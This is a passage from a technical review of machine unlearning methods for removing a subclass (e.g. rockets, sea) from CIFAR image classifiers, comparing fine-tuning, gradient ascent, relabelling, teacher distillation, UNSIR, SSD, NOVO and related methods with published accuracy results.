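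The definition works poorly for a small subclass. Rockets make up 1% of CIFAR-20, so a test that outputs "rockets only" whenever it is given a rocket would always identify the rocket-only source and would be wrong about the full dataset 1% of the time. The full dataset is also 99% retained images. Both conditions could therefore hold, or very nearly hold, before any rockets are deleted.

An earlier version of the framework, by Allouah and colleagues, requires the KL divergence from $P_u$ to $P_e$ to exceed a threshold. If rockets look like nothing else in the data, that divergence is $\log(1/s)$, where $s$ is their share of the edited dataset. It rises slowly as rockets are deleted, from 4.6 with all 500 to 5.3 with 250 and 6.9 with 50, and becomes infinite only when none remain.

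Deleting part of a subpopulation is more promising when the unwanted material is a large share of the data, no individual is entitled to have a particular item removed, and the owner mainly wants to weaken an overall tendency in the model. An example is toxic comments that make up a fifth of a text collection. Partial deletion does not suit an owner who wants the model to behave as if it had never trained on rockets.

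### Fine-tuning on the retain set

Fine-tuning is ordinary training, continued from the existing weights on the retained images alone. It minimises

$$L_{\mathrm{FT}}=\frac{1}{|D_r|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_r}\ell(f(x),y).$$

This loss has no term for the rockets. The model forgets them only if its weights drift while no training image preserves what it learned about them, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. In a well-trained model, the loss on the retained images is already low, so its slope is small and the weights hardly move. A higher learning rate makes each change larger, which increases the drift but also disturbs what the model has learned about everything else.

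Published results include both lost accuracy on the retained subclasses and incomplete forgetting. Foster and colleagues fine-tuned their ResNet-18 for five epochs, and its accuracy on rockets fell from 79.3% to 9.8%, close to the retrained model's 10.7%. But its accuracy on the retained subclasses also fell, from 82.5% to 72.4%, compared with 81.5% after retraining. Their Vision Transformer's accuracy on the retained subclasses fell by about the same amount, from 95.7% to 85.7%. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, fine-tuning kept test accuracy at 79.7%, slightly above the retrained model's 78.5%, but the fine-tuned model still classified 95.5% of the removed images of boys and girls as "people", compared with 88.2% after retraining.

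The ten-point loss on retained images makes the rocket score less impressive. A model that has become worse at nearly everything will often be worse at rockets too, even if it retains much of what it learned from them. This general decline might also explain why the fine-tuned model scores 82.7% on sea, almost nine points below the retrained model.

Fine-tuning may save little time either. Foster and colleagues' timings include loading and testing the model. Without that time, fine-tuning the Vision Transformer for five epochs took more than half as long as retraining it. An owner in that position should probably retrain.

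### Gradient ascent

Gradient ascent reverses the usual training step on the forget set. It minimises the negative of the loss:

$$L_{\mathrm{GA}}=-\frac{1}{|D_f|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_f}\ell(f(x),y).$$

The size of a step depends on the slope of the loss, which has magnitude $1-p_y$ with respect to the correct label's score. If the model gives a memorised rocket a probability of 0.999 for "vehicles 2", the slope is only 0.001 and the first steps change very little. Di and colleagues give this as a main reason why plain ascent disappoints. Once the probability has dropped to 0.1, the slope is 0.9, and it stays large from then on. Because the loss has no upper limit, ascent does not automatically stop at the retrained model's accuracy, so the owner has to choose when to stop.

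Di and colleagues also prove, using a standard approximation, that gradient ascent reaches the retrained weights only if the forget set's gradients at the original and retrained weights are exact opposites after adjusting for the curvature of the loss. Real models are unlikely to meet this condition, and when they don't, ascent can leave the weights further from the retrained ones than they were at the start.

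The table above shows that ascent lowered accuracy on boys and girls much too far, to 8.1%, compared with 88.2% for the retrained model. The procedure is the same whether the goal is to forget boys and girls or all people, and accuracy on all people was 7.0%, so accuracy on the siblings (babies, men and women) must have fallen to about 6%.

The usual remedy is to combine ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. For a batch $B_r$ of retained images and a batch $B_f$ of images to forget, Di and colleagues use a loss of the form

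$$L=p\sum_{(x,y)\in B_r}\ell(f(x),y)-(1-p)\sum_{(x,y)\in B_f}\ell(f(x),y),$$

with $p$ between 0 and 1. They also modify the labels in the second sum, so that the model spreads its probability evenly over the other labels as well as lowering the old one. The strength of this change varies from image to image. Their reasoning is that an image with many close neighbours in the retain set needs less forgetting. That idea suits subclasses, since a sea image that resembles retained photographs of plains should mostly keep its label.

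TARF uses a similar combination, but the ascent part weakens over time:

$$L_{\mathrm{TARF}}=-\frac{k(t)}{|D_f|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_f}\ell(f(x),y)+\frac{1}{|D_r|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_r}\ell(f(x),y).$$

This form applies when the forget set is complete. The factor $k(t)$ shrinks during training, and the last epochs are plain fine-tuning, so the model can settle near the retrained one. On boys and girls, TARF reached 84.8%, closer to 88.2% than either fine-tuning or ascent alone. Zhu and colleagues ran a second test on CIFAR-10 with cars and trucks merged into one class. After forgetting the cars, the model labelled 89.9% of them correctly, compared with 87.8% after retraining.

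These are good results, but they depend on the starting value of $k$. Zhu and colleagues set it to 0.5 for the CIFAR-100 subclass test and 0.04 for the CIFAR-10 one. An owner without a retrained model would have little basis for choosing between values that differ more than tenfold. Both tests also involve subclasses with very similar siblings, so they don't show whether TARF would bring rockets down to about 11%.

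### Random relabelling

Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh introduced this method in 2021 in a paper called *Amnesiac Machine Learning*, and many comparisons refer to it as "amnesiac". It gives every image in the forget set a random wrong label $y^{*}$ and continues training:

$$L_{\mathrm{RL}}=\frac{1}{|D_f|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_f}\ell(f(x),y^{*}),\qquad y^{*}\neq y.$$

Most versions train on the retained images at the same time. Unlike the loss in gradient ascent, this loss has a minimum. Each rocket photograph gets a random wrong label, so the best prediction for rockets in general is a probability of 1/19 for each of the 19 wrong labels and zero for "vehicles 2". The method therefore pushes forget accuracy toward 0% for every subclass, regardless of how accurate a retrained model would be on it.

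Foster and colleagues' relabelled ResNet-18 scored 0.8% on rockets. It scored 46.8% on sea, presumably because it kept learning from the retained plains and clouds that such images are "natural scenes". The sea score is far above the method's 0% target and far below the retrained model's 91.5%.

*Decoupled Distillation to Erase* (Zhou, 2025) identifies another weakness of relabelling methods by rewriting their loss as a forgetting part and a retention part. These methods optimise the forgetting part implicitly but provide no explicit supervision for retention. Zhou therefore preserves the relative sizes of the original model's probabilities for the remaining classes, so that the model still rates a forgotten image as more like some of those classes than others.

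Settings matter as much for relabelling as they do for fine-tuning. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, the relabelled model still classified 87.1% of the removed images of boys and girls as "people", almost the same share as after retraining, though results varied by seven points between runs. However, its confidence in these images was quite different from the retrained model's. A membership inference attack based on confidence classed 98% of them as unseen, compared with 26% after retraining.

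### Competent and incompetent teachers

Chundawat and colleagues train the model, here called the student, to copy the outputs of two other networks. The competent teacher is the original model, and the incompetent teacher is a network with random weights. The student starts as a copy of the original. With $u=1$ for an image in the forget set and $u=0$ for a retained one, the loss is

$$L(x)=(1-u)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\mathrm{comp}}(x)\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{stud}}(x)\big)+u\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\mathrm{inc}}(x)\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{stud}}(x)\big),$$

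where each $p$ is a network's full list of 20 probabilities.

The competent teacher supplies the kind of supervision that Zhou finds missing in relabelling. The student must reproduce all 20 probabilities that the original model gives for an image of a tractor, and these carry more information than the label alone. The method is also fast. After subtracting the time for loading and testing, Foster and colleagues' figures for forgetting rockets are roughly 6 seconds for the teacher method, 44 for fine-tuning and 340 for retraining.

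Its weakness is the incompetent teacher, a network with random weights. Such a network has no basis for favouring "vehicles 2" for a rocket or "natural scenes" for the sea, so the student learns to guess in both cases. Guessing is nearly right for rockets, where the student scored 6.4%, but wrong for sea, where the student scored 75.1%.

The method may also change the network in ways that output tests do not detect. *RULER* (2026) replaced the competent teacher with the true labels and tested this version on tabular data. This version passed the output tests for all three sizes of forget set. But when the forget set was 1% of the data, it moved the deleted records further from the retained ones in the network's internal features than any of four other approximate methods did.

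A better teacher for subclass unlearning would be trained on the sibling subclasses but not on the removed images. A small network trained from scratch without rocket or sea images would label few rockets "vehicles 2" but most sea images "natural scenes", so the target would vary with the subclass. Chundawat and colleagues' alternative guide, which they train briefly on half of the retained data, works on this principle.

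The teacher can apparently be a small network. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) compared several teacher designs in a newer method and found that a shallow network and ResNet-8 performed about as well as the much deeper ResNet-56. A teacher built on the original model's features prevented effective unlearning because those features already encoded the deleted images. An owner who wants to save time should therefore train a smaller network rather than reuse part of the original model.

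### Error-maximising noise and repair

Tarun, Chundawat and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Yet Effective Machine Unlearning*, proposed UNSIR for removing whole classes without going through the full training set. It has three steps:

1. Keep the weights fixed and create noise images that the model is as sure as possible do not belong to the class. Starting from random pixels, adjust the noise $\eta$ to maximise $\ell(f(\eta),y)-\lambda\lVert\eta\rVert^2$, where $y$ is the label of the class to forget and the second term keeps the pixel values moderate.
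2. Impair the model by training it on the noise images with the label $y$, mixed with some retained images.
3. Repair the model by training it on retained images alone.

In the second step, the model has to connect the label with images that look nothing like the class. This takes large changes to the weights, which overwrite much of what the model used to recognise the real images. In the third step, the model relearns the other classes, but the forgotten class does not return because no image of it remains.

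That last part fails for a subclass. *MUBox* (2025) classifies UNSIR as a class-wise method, and a rocket's only label is "vehicles 2". The noise probably weakens the whole superclass, and the repair then uses tanks, tractors, streetcars and lawn mowers to teach the model "vehicles 2" again. Weights that still respond to rockets can then become linked to the label again. This probably explains why Foster and colleagues' ResNet-18 still put 59.2% of rockets in "vehicles 2" after UNSIR. On sea it scored 95.5%, less than one point below the original model.

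### How the ranking changes

Foster and colleagues tested these methods, except gradient ascent, on all five subclasses. The table shows ResNet-18's forget accuracy on test images, in percent.

| Removed subclass | Retrained | Fine-tuning | Teachers | UNSIR | Amnesiac |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 10.5 | 7.5 | 8.8 | 50.6 | 1.1 |
| Rockets | 10.7 | 9.8 | 6.4 | 59.2 | 0.8 |
| Lamps | 23.0 | 17.3 | 16.8 | 50.4 | 7.4 |
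| Babies | 80.0 | 66.5 | 75.2 | 82.7 | 37.7 |
| Sea | 91.5 | 82.7 | 75.1 | 95.5 | 46.8 |

The teacher method comes closest to the retrained model on mushrooms, fine-tuning is closest on rockets and lamps, and UNSIR is closest on babies and sea. UNSIR is off by 48 points on rockets but only 4 on sea, while relabelling is off by 10 on rockets and 45 on sea. On average over the five subclasses, UNSIR and relabelling are each off by about 24 points, while fine-tuning and the teacher method are each off by between 6 and 7.

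UNSIR's success on babies and sea is weak evidence for the method, because it tends to leave forget accuracy high and the retrained model's accuracy on these two subclasses is also high. On sea, even the original model would come within five points of the retrained one. The amnesiac method's low score on rockets has a similar explanation, since the method lowers accuracy on every subclass and rockets are a subclass where accuracy should fall.

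The results on the Vision Transformer are similar, but the errors are larger. Fine-tuning is closest to the retrained model on mushrooms, rockets and lamps, though it is still off by 11 to 18 points, and UNSIR is within about one point on babies and sea. On the subclasses that should stay recognisable, the teacher method does much worse than it did on ResNet-18. It scores 26.0% on sea, compared with 95.1% for the retrained model, and varies by 14 points between runs.

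Amnesiac is the best choice on all five subclasses with ResNet-18 if the owner wants the lowest possible forget accuracy. UNSIR best preserves the original model's accuracy on the group for all five, probably because it unlearns so little.

Someone choosing among these methods should therefore first estimate the retrained model's accuracy on the forgotten subclass. If it is low, the teacher method is a reasonable first choice, because it gets fairly close to that accuracy and, in ResNet-18, keeps accuracy on the retained subclasses within about a point of its original level. Fine-tuning gets slightly closer on some subclasses but lowers accuracy on the retained ones by ten points. If the retrained model's accuracy is high, no method needs to change the original model's predictions much, and the owner should be most wary of methods that aim for random guessing or zero accuracy on the forgotten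 subclass.

### Twin Machine Unlearning

Most of these methods have the wrong target built into their loss. Niu and colleagues try to supply the right one in Twin Machine Unlearning. Once their small classifier has sorted the forgotten images into easy and hard ones, they train the model to maximise

$$L_{\mathrm{hard}}(\theta)-L_{\mathrm{easy}}(\theta),$$

where the two terms are the losses on the hard and easy parts of the forget set. This amounts to gradient ascent on the hard images and ordinary training on the easy ones.

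Each of their forget sets contains random images from one class, 100 for CIFAR and 50 for VGGFaces2, a collection of celebrity faces. The table shows the average gap in percentage points between the unlearned and retrained models' accuracy on the deleted images, for the two sets of ResNet-18 tests on CIFAR and for the VGGFaces2 tests.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | VGGFaces2 |
|---|---|---|---|
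| Twin Machine Unlearning | 4.2 | 7.9 | 3.0 |
| Teachers | 8.0 | 19.4 | 10.7 |
| Fine-tuning | 13.1 | 18.7 | 9.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 76.3 | 57.4 | 30.2 |
| Random relabelling | 86.9 | 66.9 | 90.6 |

(For the faces, the fine-tuning and relabelling gaps are differences between average accuracies, which Niu and colleagues report without a separate gap.)

Twin Machine Unlearning has the smallest gap in every column. On CIFAR-10, the model classified 90.8% of the deleted images correctly, compared with 86.9% after retraining, and its test accuracy fell by only half a percentage point from the original 85.4%. Fine-tuning left accuracy on the deleted images at 100%, because the model had memorised them and thousands of similar images of the same class stayed in the training data.

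The method predicts which images are easy or hard less well than these gaps suggest. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the small classifier's predictions were correct for 88.8% of the deleted images on average. But calling every image easy would have been correct for 86.9%, because the retrained model classified that share correctly. With only one of its three measurements, the loss in a briefly trained fresh network, the small classifier still reaches 88.3%. The method may match the retrained model's number of errors better than it matches which images the retrained model gets wrong.

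A direct comparison of outputs gives it modest support. Niu and colleagues measured the average distance between the unlearned and retrained models' outputs on the deleted images. On CIFAR-10, the distance was 0.49 for their method, 0.58 for fine-tuning and 0.71 for the teachers. Their method's advantage over the next best was larger on CIFAR-100, where the distance was 0.28, compared with 0.56 for fine-tuning and 0.41 for the teachers.

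None of this tests the method on a complete subclass, and the held-out images in the twin problem are a poor guide to that case. The owner might get a better twin by collecting photographs of a kind of vehicle that the original model never trained on, such as snowmobiles, and training a copy of the model to label them "vehicles 2". The original model would then be an exact reference for forgetting an entire subclass, and the small classifier could learn from that reference. A single new subclass might still be a poor guide to rockets, since snowmobiles look more like tractors than rockets do, so the owner would need several that differ in how closely they resemble the siblings.

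## Shrinking the weights that serve the subclass

Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), a method from Foster and colleagues, requires no further training. It estimates how much each weight matters for the rocket images and for the training data as a whole, then shrinks the weights that matter far more for the rockets. The reasoning is that some weights in a large network help detect general features, such as edges, while others specialise in a few kinds of image. If that is true, an owner can remove what is specific to rockets and leave the rest of the model alone.

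### Measuring a weight's importance

SSD measures importance with the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix. For a weight $\theta_i$ and a set of images $D$, Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, write it as

$$F_i(D)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\left(\frac{\partial \ell(f_\theta(x),y)}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^2.$$

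For each image, this squares the slope of the loss with respect to the weight, then averages the squares over all the images. Squaring keeps positive and negative slopes from cancelling in the average.

The squared slope approximates the curvature of the loss. A well-trained model is near a minimum of the loss, where changing the weight by a small amount $\delta$ raises the average loss on $D$ by roughly $\tfrac12F_i(D)\,\delta^2$. The same change should therefore raise the average loss on rockets $F_i(D_f)/F_i(D)$ times as much as it raises the average loss on all training images. SSD uses only this ratio to find the weights that serve rockets.

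The approximation holds for small changes to one weight at a time, while SSD makes large changes to many weights at once. A few images can also dominate the average. If the model assigns "vehicles 2" a probability of 0.5 for one rocket image and 0.999 for another, the first image contributes about 250,000 times as much to the importance, other things being equal.

### The selection rule and the shrinking factor

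SSD selects a weight if

$$F_i(D_f)>\alpha\,F_i(D),$$

and multiplies each selected weight by

$$\beta_i=\min\left(\frac{\lambda\,F_i(D)}{F_i(D_f)},\,1\right).$$

The threshold $\alpha$ sets how specialised a weight must be before SSD shrinks it, and $\lambda$ sets how much of its value remains. The cap of 1 prevents weights from growing. For ResNet-18 on the CIFAR datasets, Foster and colleagues use $\alpha=10$ and $\lambda=1$.

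Suppose a weight of 0.40 has an importance of 0.001 to all the data and 0.020 to the rockets. The ratio is 20, which exceeds the threshold of 10, so SSD multiplies the weight by $0.001/0.020=0.05$, shrinking it to 0.02. If its importance to the rockets were 0.008, the ratio would be 8 and SSD would leave the weight at 0.40.

The shrinking is not very gradual with the settings Foster and colleagues use, although they present it as a more gradual alternative to setting weights to zero. A selected weight keeps less than $\lambda/\alpha$ of its value, here 10%, so a weight with a ratio of 9.9 is unchanged, while one with a ratio of 10.1 loses about 90% of its value.

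The comparison uses all the training data, not just the retain set, to save time. The owner can calculate $F_i(D)$ once, store it and discard the images, and each later request then needs only the forget set. Storing these values saves about 84% of SSD's computing time. SSD also changes only 1.7% of the weights when it makes a ResNet-18 trained on all 100 classes of CIFAR-100 forget rockets.

### Results on the five subclasses

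The table shows accuracy on test images of the removed subclass, in percent, from Foster and colleagues' experiments.

| Removed subclass | ResNet-18, retrained | ResNet-18, SSD | ViT, retrained | ViT, SSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 10.5 | 0.8 | 26.6 | 6.7 |
| Rockets | 10.7 | 2.2 | 22.3 | 5.1 |
| Lamps | 23.0 | 0.0 | 34.6 | 14.6 |
| Babies | 80.0 | 8.9 | 93.2 | 94.1 |
| Sea | 91.5 | 75.4 | 95.1 | 97.1 |

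On ResNet-18, SSD lowers accuracy too far on every forgotten subclass, and by 71 points on babies. Its accuracy differs from the retrained model's by about 26 points on average, slightly more than with the worst of the four fine-tuning methods that Foster and colleagues also tested. On the Vision Transformer, the average difference is 12 points. Ordinary fine-tuning, the closest of the four there, does about as well but lowers accuracy on the retained subclasses by 8 to 10 points, while SSD lowers it by at most 0.6.

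Retained accuracy is SSD's main strength. After SSD removes rockets, retained accuracy is 82.4% on ResNet-18 (originally 82.5%) and 95.1% on the Vision Transformer (originally 95.7%). After it removes sea, the figures are 81.7% and 95.6%, also within a point of the original.

SSD's good scores on babies and sea in the Vision Transformer are weak evidence of unlearning, as UNSIR's were, because the original model already scores close to the retrained one on both subclasses. A membership inference attack also flags more of the deleted sea images after SSD than after retraining.

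SSD is faster than retraining. Excluding the time to load and test the model, SSD took roughly 8 seconds to remove rockets from ResNet-18, while retraining took roughly 340. On the Vision Transformer, SSD took about 160 seconds and retraining about 1,600.

Foster and colleagues report no spread for these SSD scores because the method should give the same result each time it is run on the same model. But the result can differ between trained models. Lanyon and colleagues trained 75 ResNet-18s on CIFAR-20 and applied SSD to each. After subclass removal, the retained accuracy had an average variance of 23 across models (a standard deviation of nearly 5 points), and one of the five subclasses accounted for most of it.

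Lanyon and colleagues also found that the original code mistakenly averages the slopes over a batch of images before squaring them. Slopes from different classes partly cancel in a mixed batch, and probably cancel less in a batch of rockets, so the code is likely to exaggerate the ratio. When they corrected the formula without retuning $\alpha$, retained accuracy hardly varied between models, but forget accuracy varied by about 17 points. The published 2.2% for rockets may therefore not carry over to another model, and an owner needs to know which version of the code produced a given $\alpha$.

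### Fisher Forgetting

Golatkar and colleagues had already used Fisher information in a method called Fisher Forgetting, which adds random noise to every weight:

$$S(w_i)=w_i+c\,F_i(D_r)^{-1/4}\,n_i,\qquad n_i\sim\mathcal N(0,1).$$

The constant $c$ sets the overall amount of noise. Weights that matter little to the retained images receive the most noise, on the assumption that what they store is either useless or specific to the forget set.

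Foster and colleagues found that this procedure ruined their ResNet-18. After they used it to remove rockets, the model classified 5.2% of the retained images correctly, about the same as random guessing among 20 labels. The procedure took 6,154 seconds, almost 14 times as long as retraining.

The method did better in Golatkar and colleagues' own tests, on a smaller network that they had pretrained on similar images. After removing 100 CIFAR-10 images of one class, the network misclassified 23.3% of them, compared with 19.3% for a network retrained without them. But it also misclassified 8.0% of the retained training images, while the retrained network got all of them right. The method assumes that the original and retrained weights are close, which is more plausible when both networks start from the same pretrained network.

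### Features that the siblings share

SSD compares rockets with the whole training set, 95% of which comes from other superclasses. This makes it hard to distinguish a weight that serves rockets from one that serves "vehicles 2" in general. If $s$ is the forget set's share of the data,

$$F_i(D)=s\,F_i(D_f)+(1-s)\,F_i(D_r).$$

For rockets, $s$ is 0.01. The table applies this formula, with $\lambda=1$, to three idealised weights. Each weight is equally important to all the images listed for it and irrelevant to all others.

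| Images that the weight serves | Ratio | With α = 10 | With α = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rockets only | 100 | Shrinks to 1% | Shrinks to 1% |
| All five subclasses of "vehicles 2" | 20 | Shrinks to 5% | Unchanged |
| All training images | 1 | Unchanged | Unchanged |

With a threshold of 10, SSD shrinks a weight almost to zero even if it matters as much for tanks and tractors as for rockets. With a threshold of 25, it leaves that weight unchanged. Foster and colleagues used 10 for ResNet-18 and 25 for the Vision Transformer, which may explain why ResNet-18 lost almost all its accuracy on babies and the Vision Transformer kept it. This is an inference, since the two networks differ in other ways and real weights are less clear-cut than in this example. It also fits the CelebA test by Cheng and colleagues, in which SSD halved accuracy on the sibling subclasses.

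When the owner removes the whole "vehicles 2" class, shrinking a weight that serves all five subclasses is the right thing to do. The method also cannot push accuracy on the class too low, because the retrained model's accuracy there is already zero. SSD brought accuracy on the class to 0% in both networks, and ResNet-18's accuracy on the retained data rose from 82.7% to 83.0%.

Vahedifar, Bozorgtabar and Zhang (2026), in *Learning with Unlearning*, treat shared weights separately. They calculate each weight's importance to the forget set and to a sample of retained images, and scale both so that they are comparable. The method protects weights that matter mainly to the retained images and resets those that matter mainly to the forget set to fresh random values. For weights that matter to both, it uses gradient ascent on the forget set, but first removes the part of the step that would change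 the retained loss:

$$g_{\perp}=g_f-\frac{\langle g_f,g_r\rangle}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\,g_r.$$

$g_f$ is the gradient of the loss on the forget set, and $g_r$ is the gradient of the loss on the retained sample. The published version adds a tiny constant to the denominator. The protection is approximate because it holds only for small steps, and it covers only the kinds of images in the retained sample. An owner removing rockets would need plenty of tanks, tractors, streetcars and lawn mowers in that sample.

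### Choosing the threshold

Foster and colleagues chose $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ with an automatic search of 50 runs on rockets and the whole "vehicles 2" class, then used the same ResNet-18 values for every other CIFAR task. They therefore unlearned the baby subclass with a threshold tuned on tasks where accuracy should fall a long way.

A poor threshold can also reduce accuracy on the other classes. With $\alpha=10$, unlearning the "baby" class from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 cut accuracy on the other 99 classes from 76.4% to 44.1%. With $\alpha=20$, accuracy on those classes was 73.0%, and the model still labelled none of the baby images correctly.

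SSD also applies the same threshold to every layer. *FiCABU* (2025) instead scales $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ with layer depth, and reports better accuracy on the retained data in every case it tested, with forget accuracy still near random guessing. Forget accuracy that low would be appropriate for forgetting a whole class, but not for forgetting the sea subclass.

An owner who has estimated the retrained model's accuracy on the subclass can try several thresholds with little computation, because the importance values for the original model stay the same and only the selection of weights changes. The best threshold brings accuracy on the subclass closest to the estimate without lowering accuracy on the retained subclasses.

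### Repeated and large requests

SSD can only shrink weights, and nothing restores them. If a weight that serves all of "vehicles 2" has a ratio of 20 when the owner removes rockets, and again when the owner removes tanks, it ends at 5% of 5%, or 0.25%, of its original value. Foster and colleagues acknowledge that without a repair step, SSD can handle only a limited number of requests before retained accuracy falls.

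The stored importance values also go out of date as the weights change. Foster and colleagues expect this, at most, to protect some weights that have already shrunk. But once the shared weights have shrunk, recognising tractors may depend more heavily on the weights that remain, which the old values would protect too little. Recalculating the values would solve this, but only if the owner has kept the training images.

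Combining many requests into one creates the opposite problem. Since $F_i(D)$ includes the forget set, the ratio can never exceed $1/s$. If the owner removes a fifth of the data, no weight can have a ratio above 5, and a threshold of 5 or more selects nothing. (The batch averaging in the original code makes this limit approximate.)

In *NOVO*'s tests, SSD became less effective as the number of classes to remove grew, as expected. A Vision Transformer trained on CIFAR-100 had 19.6% accuracy on the images to be forgotten after SSD was used to remove 10 random classes, 82.1% after 20 and 90.3% after 50. Dividing by the importance to the retain set instead would remove the limit, but the owner would then need the retained images for every request.

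### A version without labels

Calculating the loss requires each image's label. Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2024), in *Loss-Free Machine Unlearning*, replace Fisher information with the sensitivity of the model's output:

$$\Omega_i(D)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\left|\frac{\partial\lVert f_\theta(x)\rVert^2}{\partial\theta_i}\right|.$$

This measures how much the squared length of the output vector changes when the weight changes. The selection rule and shrinking factor stay the same.

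On ResNet-18, the label-free version forgets even more than SSD. It scores 0.0% on rockets, 0.8% on babies and 18.1% on sea. On the Vision Transformer, it scores 2.2% on rockets, but it comes closer to retraining than SSD does on lamps (24.1%) and mushrooms (31.4%).

The threshold $\alpha$ matters here too. In a test of removing the rocket class from CIFAR-100, values from 5 to 25 all gave 0% forget accuracy and kept retained accuracy between 74.7% and 76.1%. With $\alpha=1$ retained accuracy was 16.9%, and with $\alpha=50$ the model still recognised 71.9% of rockets. The wide safe range is reassuring for removing a whole class, where the target forget accuracy is zero, but it is weak evidence that the same values would work for the sea subclass.

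The practical benefit for subclass unlearning is small. The missing label would be the superclass "vehicles 2", which the owner normally has because the classifier was trained on it, and someone would still have to identify the rocket images.

### Preparing a model for later removal

NOVO trains a Vision Transformer to forget on request, so it doesn't have to search for the right weights. It gives the model a learnable "key" for every class or subclass the owner might want to remove.

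1. During training, the procedure randomly divides the subclasses into a keep list and a forget list for each batch of images.
2. Small additional networks, with about 3% as many weights as the main model, turn the two lists into extra inputs that the transformer receives at every layer alongside the image.
3. The loss rewards correct answers for images on the keep list. For the forget list, it pushes the model's scores towards uniform values and penalises it for recognising the image.
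4. To remove rockets later, the owner withdraws their key by moving rockets from the keep list to the forget list. This takes no images and no further training.

If the keep list always named the subclasses present in the batch, it would reveal the answer and the model could ignore the keys. The procedure therefore randomly drops some of those names and adds others. In a test on whole classes without this step, the model still classified 88.6% of the forgotten images correctly.

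Averaged over the same five subclasses, NOVO keeps 96.7% accuracy on the retained images, more than the retrained model's 94.6%. Its forget accuracy is 14.4%, about 40 points below the retrained model's and further from it than SSD's. A variant of SSD that needs no manual tuning scores 27%. NOVO forgets too much because its loss penalises recognising a forgotten sea image, even though a retrained model would usually recognise it from what it learned on the sibling subclasses.

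NOVO handles large requests much better than SSD. After it forgot 50 random classes of CIFAR-100, its accuracy on the removed images was 0.2%. But it needs a subclass label for every training image from the start, which many owners will not have. It also does not work on a model already trained in the ordinary way.

Withdrawing a key also leaves the main weights unchanged, and those weights were trained on rockets. In NOVO's tests, the main model's features were much less useful without any keys, so withdrawing keys does more than hide a label. But by the strict definition of Golatkar and colleagues, the influence of the rockets still remains. An owner would at least have to delete the parts of the additional networks that produce the rocket key, because anyone with the complete model could otherwise put rockets back on the keep list.

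### Whether selecting weights produces the forgetting

SSD and SalUn, which relabels the forget set at random and retrains only selected weights, both assume that importance scores locate the weights responsible for the unwanted images. Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, tested this assumption for SalUn. They removed whole classes, not subclasses, from ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The training procedure was the same each time, and only the choice of which weights could change was different:

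- the half with the largest gradients on the forget set, as in SalUn
- the half with the highest Fisher information on the forget set
- a random half
- all the weights.

In all four cases, the model stopped giving the removed images their old label. To see what remained inside the network, Habbati and colleagues averaged the internal features of five images of the forgotten class and checked whether other images of the class lay closest to that average. On CIFAR-10, this identified between 93.2% and 93.9% of them for all four choices, compared with 41.5% in a retrained model, so careful selection had removed no more information than random selection. The test was uninformative on CIFAR-100, because even an untrained network scored nearly as high as the retrained one. Training a simple classifier on the features, which was a more stable test there, again showed no meaningful difference.

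Their explanation is that gradients concentrate in the last layers of the network, whichever images produce them. On CIFAR-10, the last two blocks and the output layer accounted for about 92% of the squared gradient for the forget set and 95% for the retain set. The weights SalUn selected for two different classes overlapped about as much as those it selected for a class and for the retained data. Selecting by Fisher information picked nearly the same weights as SalUn.

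Unlearning did not require changing the late layers, though. Habbati and colleagues froze the last block and the output layer, leaving only a quarter of the weights trainable, and accuracy on the forgotten class still fell to between 0% and 4%. The training objective could make the model stop using a label through changes almost anywhere in the network.

This evidence weakens the claim that a high importance score marks a weight as belonging to one kind of image, but it does not refute SSD. In these experiments, training on random labels caused the forgetting, so the choice of weights could make little difference. SSD has no training step, so its effect must come from which weights it shrinks and by how much. SSD also changes far fewer weights and selects them by the ratio of two importances, whereas the Fisher selection here used only importance on the forget set.

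A direct test would be to apply SSD's shrinking factors to randomly chosen weights, using as many in each layer as SSD selects. If accuracy on rockets fell just as far and accuracy on the retained subclasses fell no further, the importance scores would add nothing beyond the choice of layer. Running this test on both rockets and sea would also show whether the scores can separate a subclass from its siblings, which whole-class experiments cannot do.

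## Protecting the sibling subclasses

A method that stops a classifier from calling an aquarium fish "fish" can also stop it from recognising sharks, because sibling subclasses share weights with the removed one. Cheng and colleagues measured this damage by removing aquarium fish from a ResNet-18 trained on the 20 superclasses of CIFAR-100. They scored the siblings (flatfish, rays, sharks and trout) separately from the other 19 superclasses.

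### How an average hides the damage

The worst result came from DELETE, which Zhou designed for removing whole classes. It reduced accuracy on the other fish from 80.0% to 2.8%, while accuracy on test images from other superclasses fell only from 85.3% to 82.1%. These siblings make up only 400 of the 9,900 retained test images, so average accuracy on the retained images fell only from 85.1% to 78.9%.

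The table gives accuracy in percent. The last column is the average over all retained test images and can be calculated from the two columns before it.

| Method | Aquarium fish, training | Other fish, test | Other superclasses, test | All retained, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100.0 | 80.0 | 85.3 | 85.1 |
| Retrained model | 38.4 | 83.9 | 83.4 | 83.4 |
| Cheng and colleagues | 0.0 | 78.2 | 81.1 | 81.0 |
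| L1-sparse | 55.9 | 82.4 | 84.6 | 84.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 76.7 | 77.8 | 83.9 | 83.6 |
| Munba | 33.8 | 69.8 | 75.3 | 75.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 70.5 | 59.0 | 80.6 | 79.7 |
| SCRUB | 4.5 | 54.8 | 75.4 | 74.6 |
| SSD | 37.4 | 39.3 | 67.2 | 66.1 |
| SalUn | 3.2 | 34.9 | 71.8 | 70.3 |
| GDR | 4.9 | 22.3 | 79.9 | 77.6 |
| DELETE | 0.0 | 2.8 | 82.1 | 78.9 |

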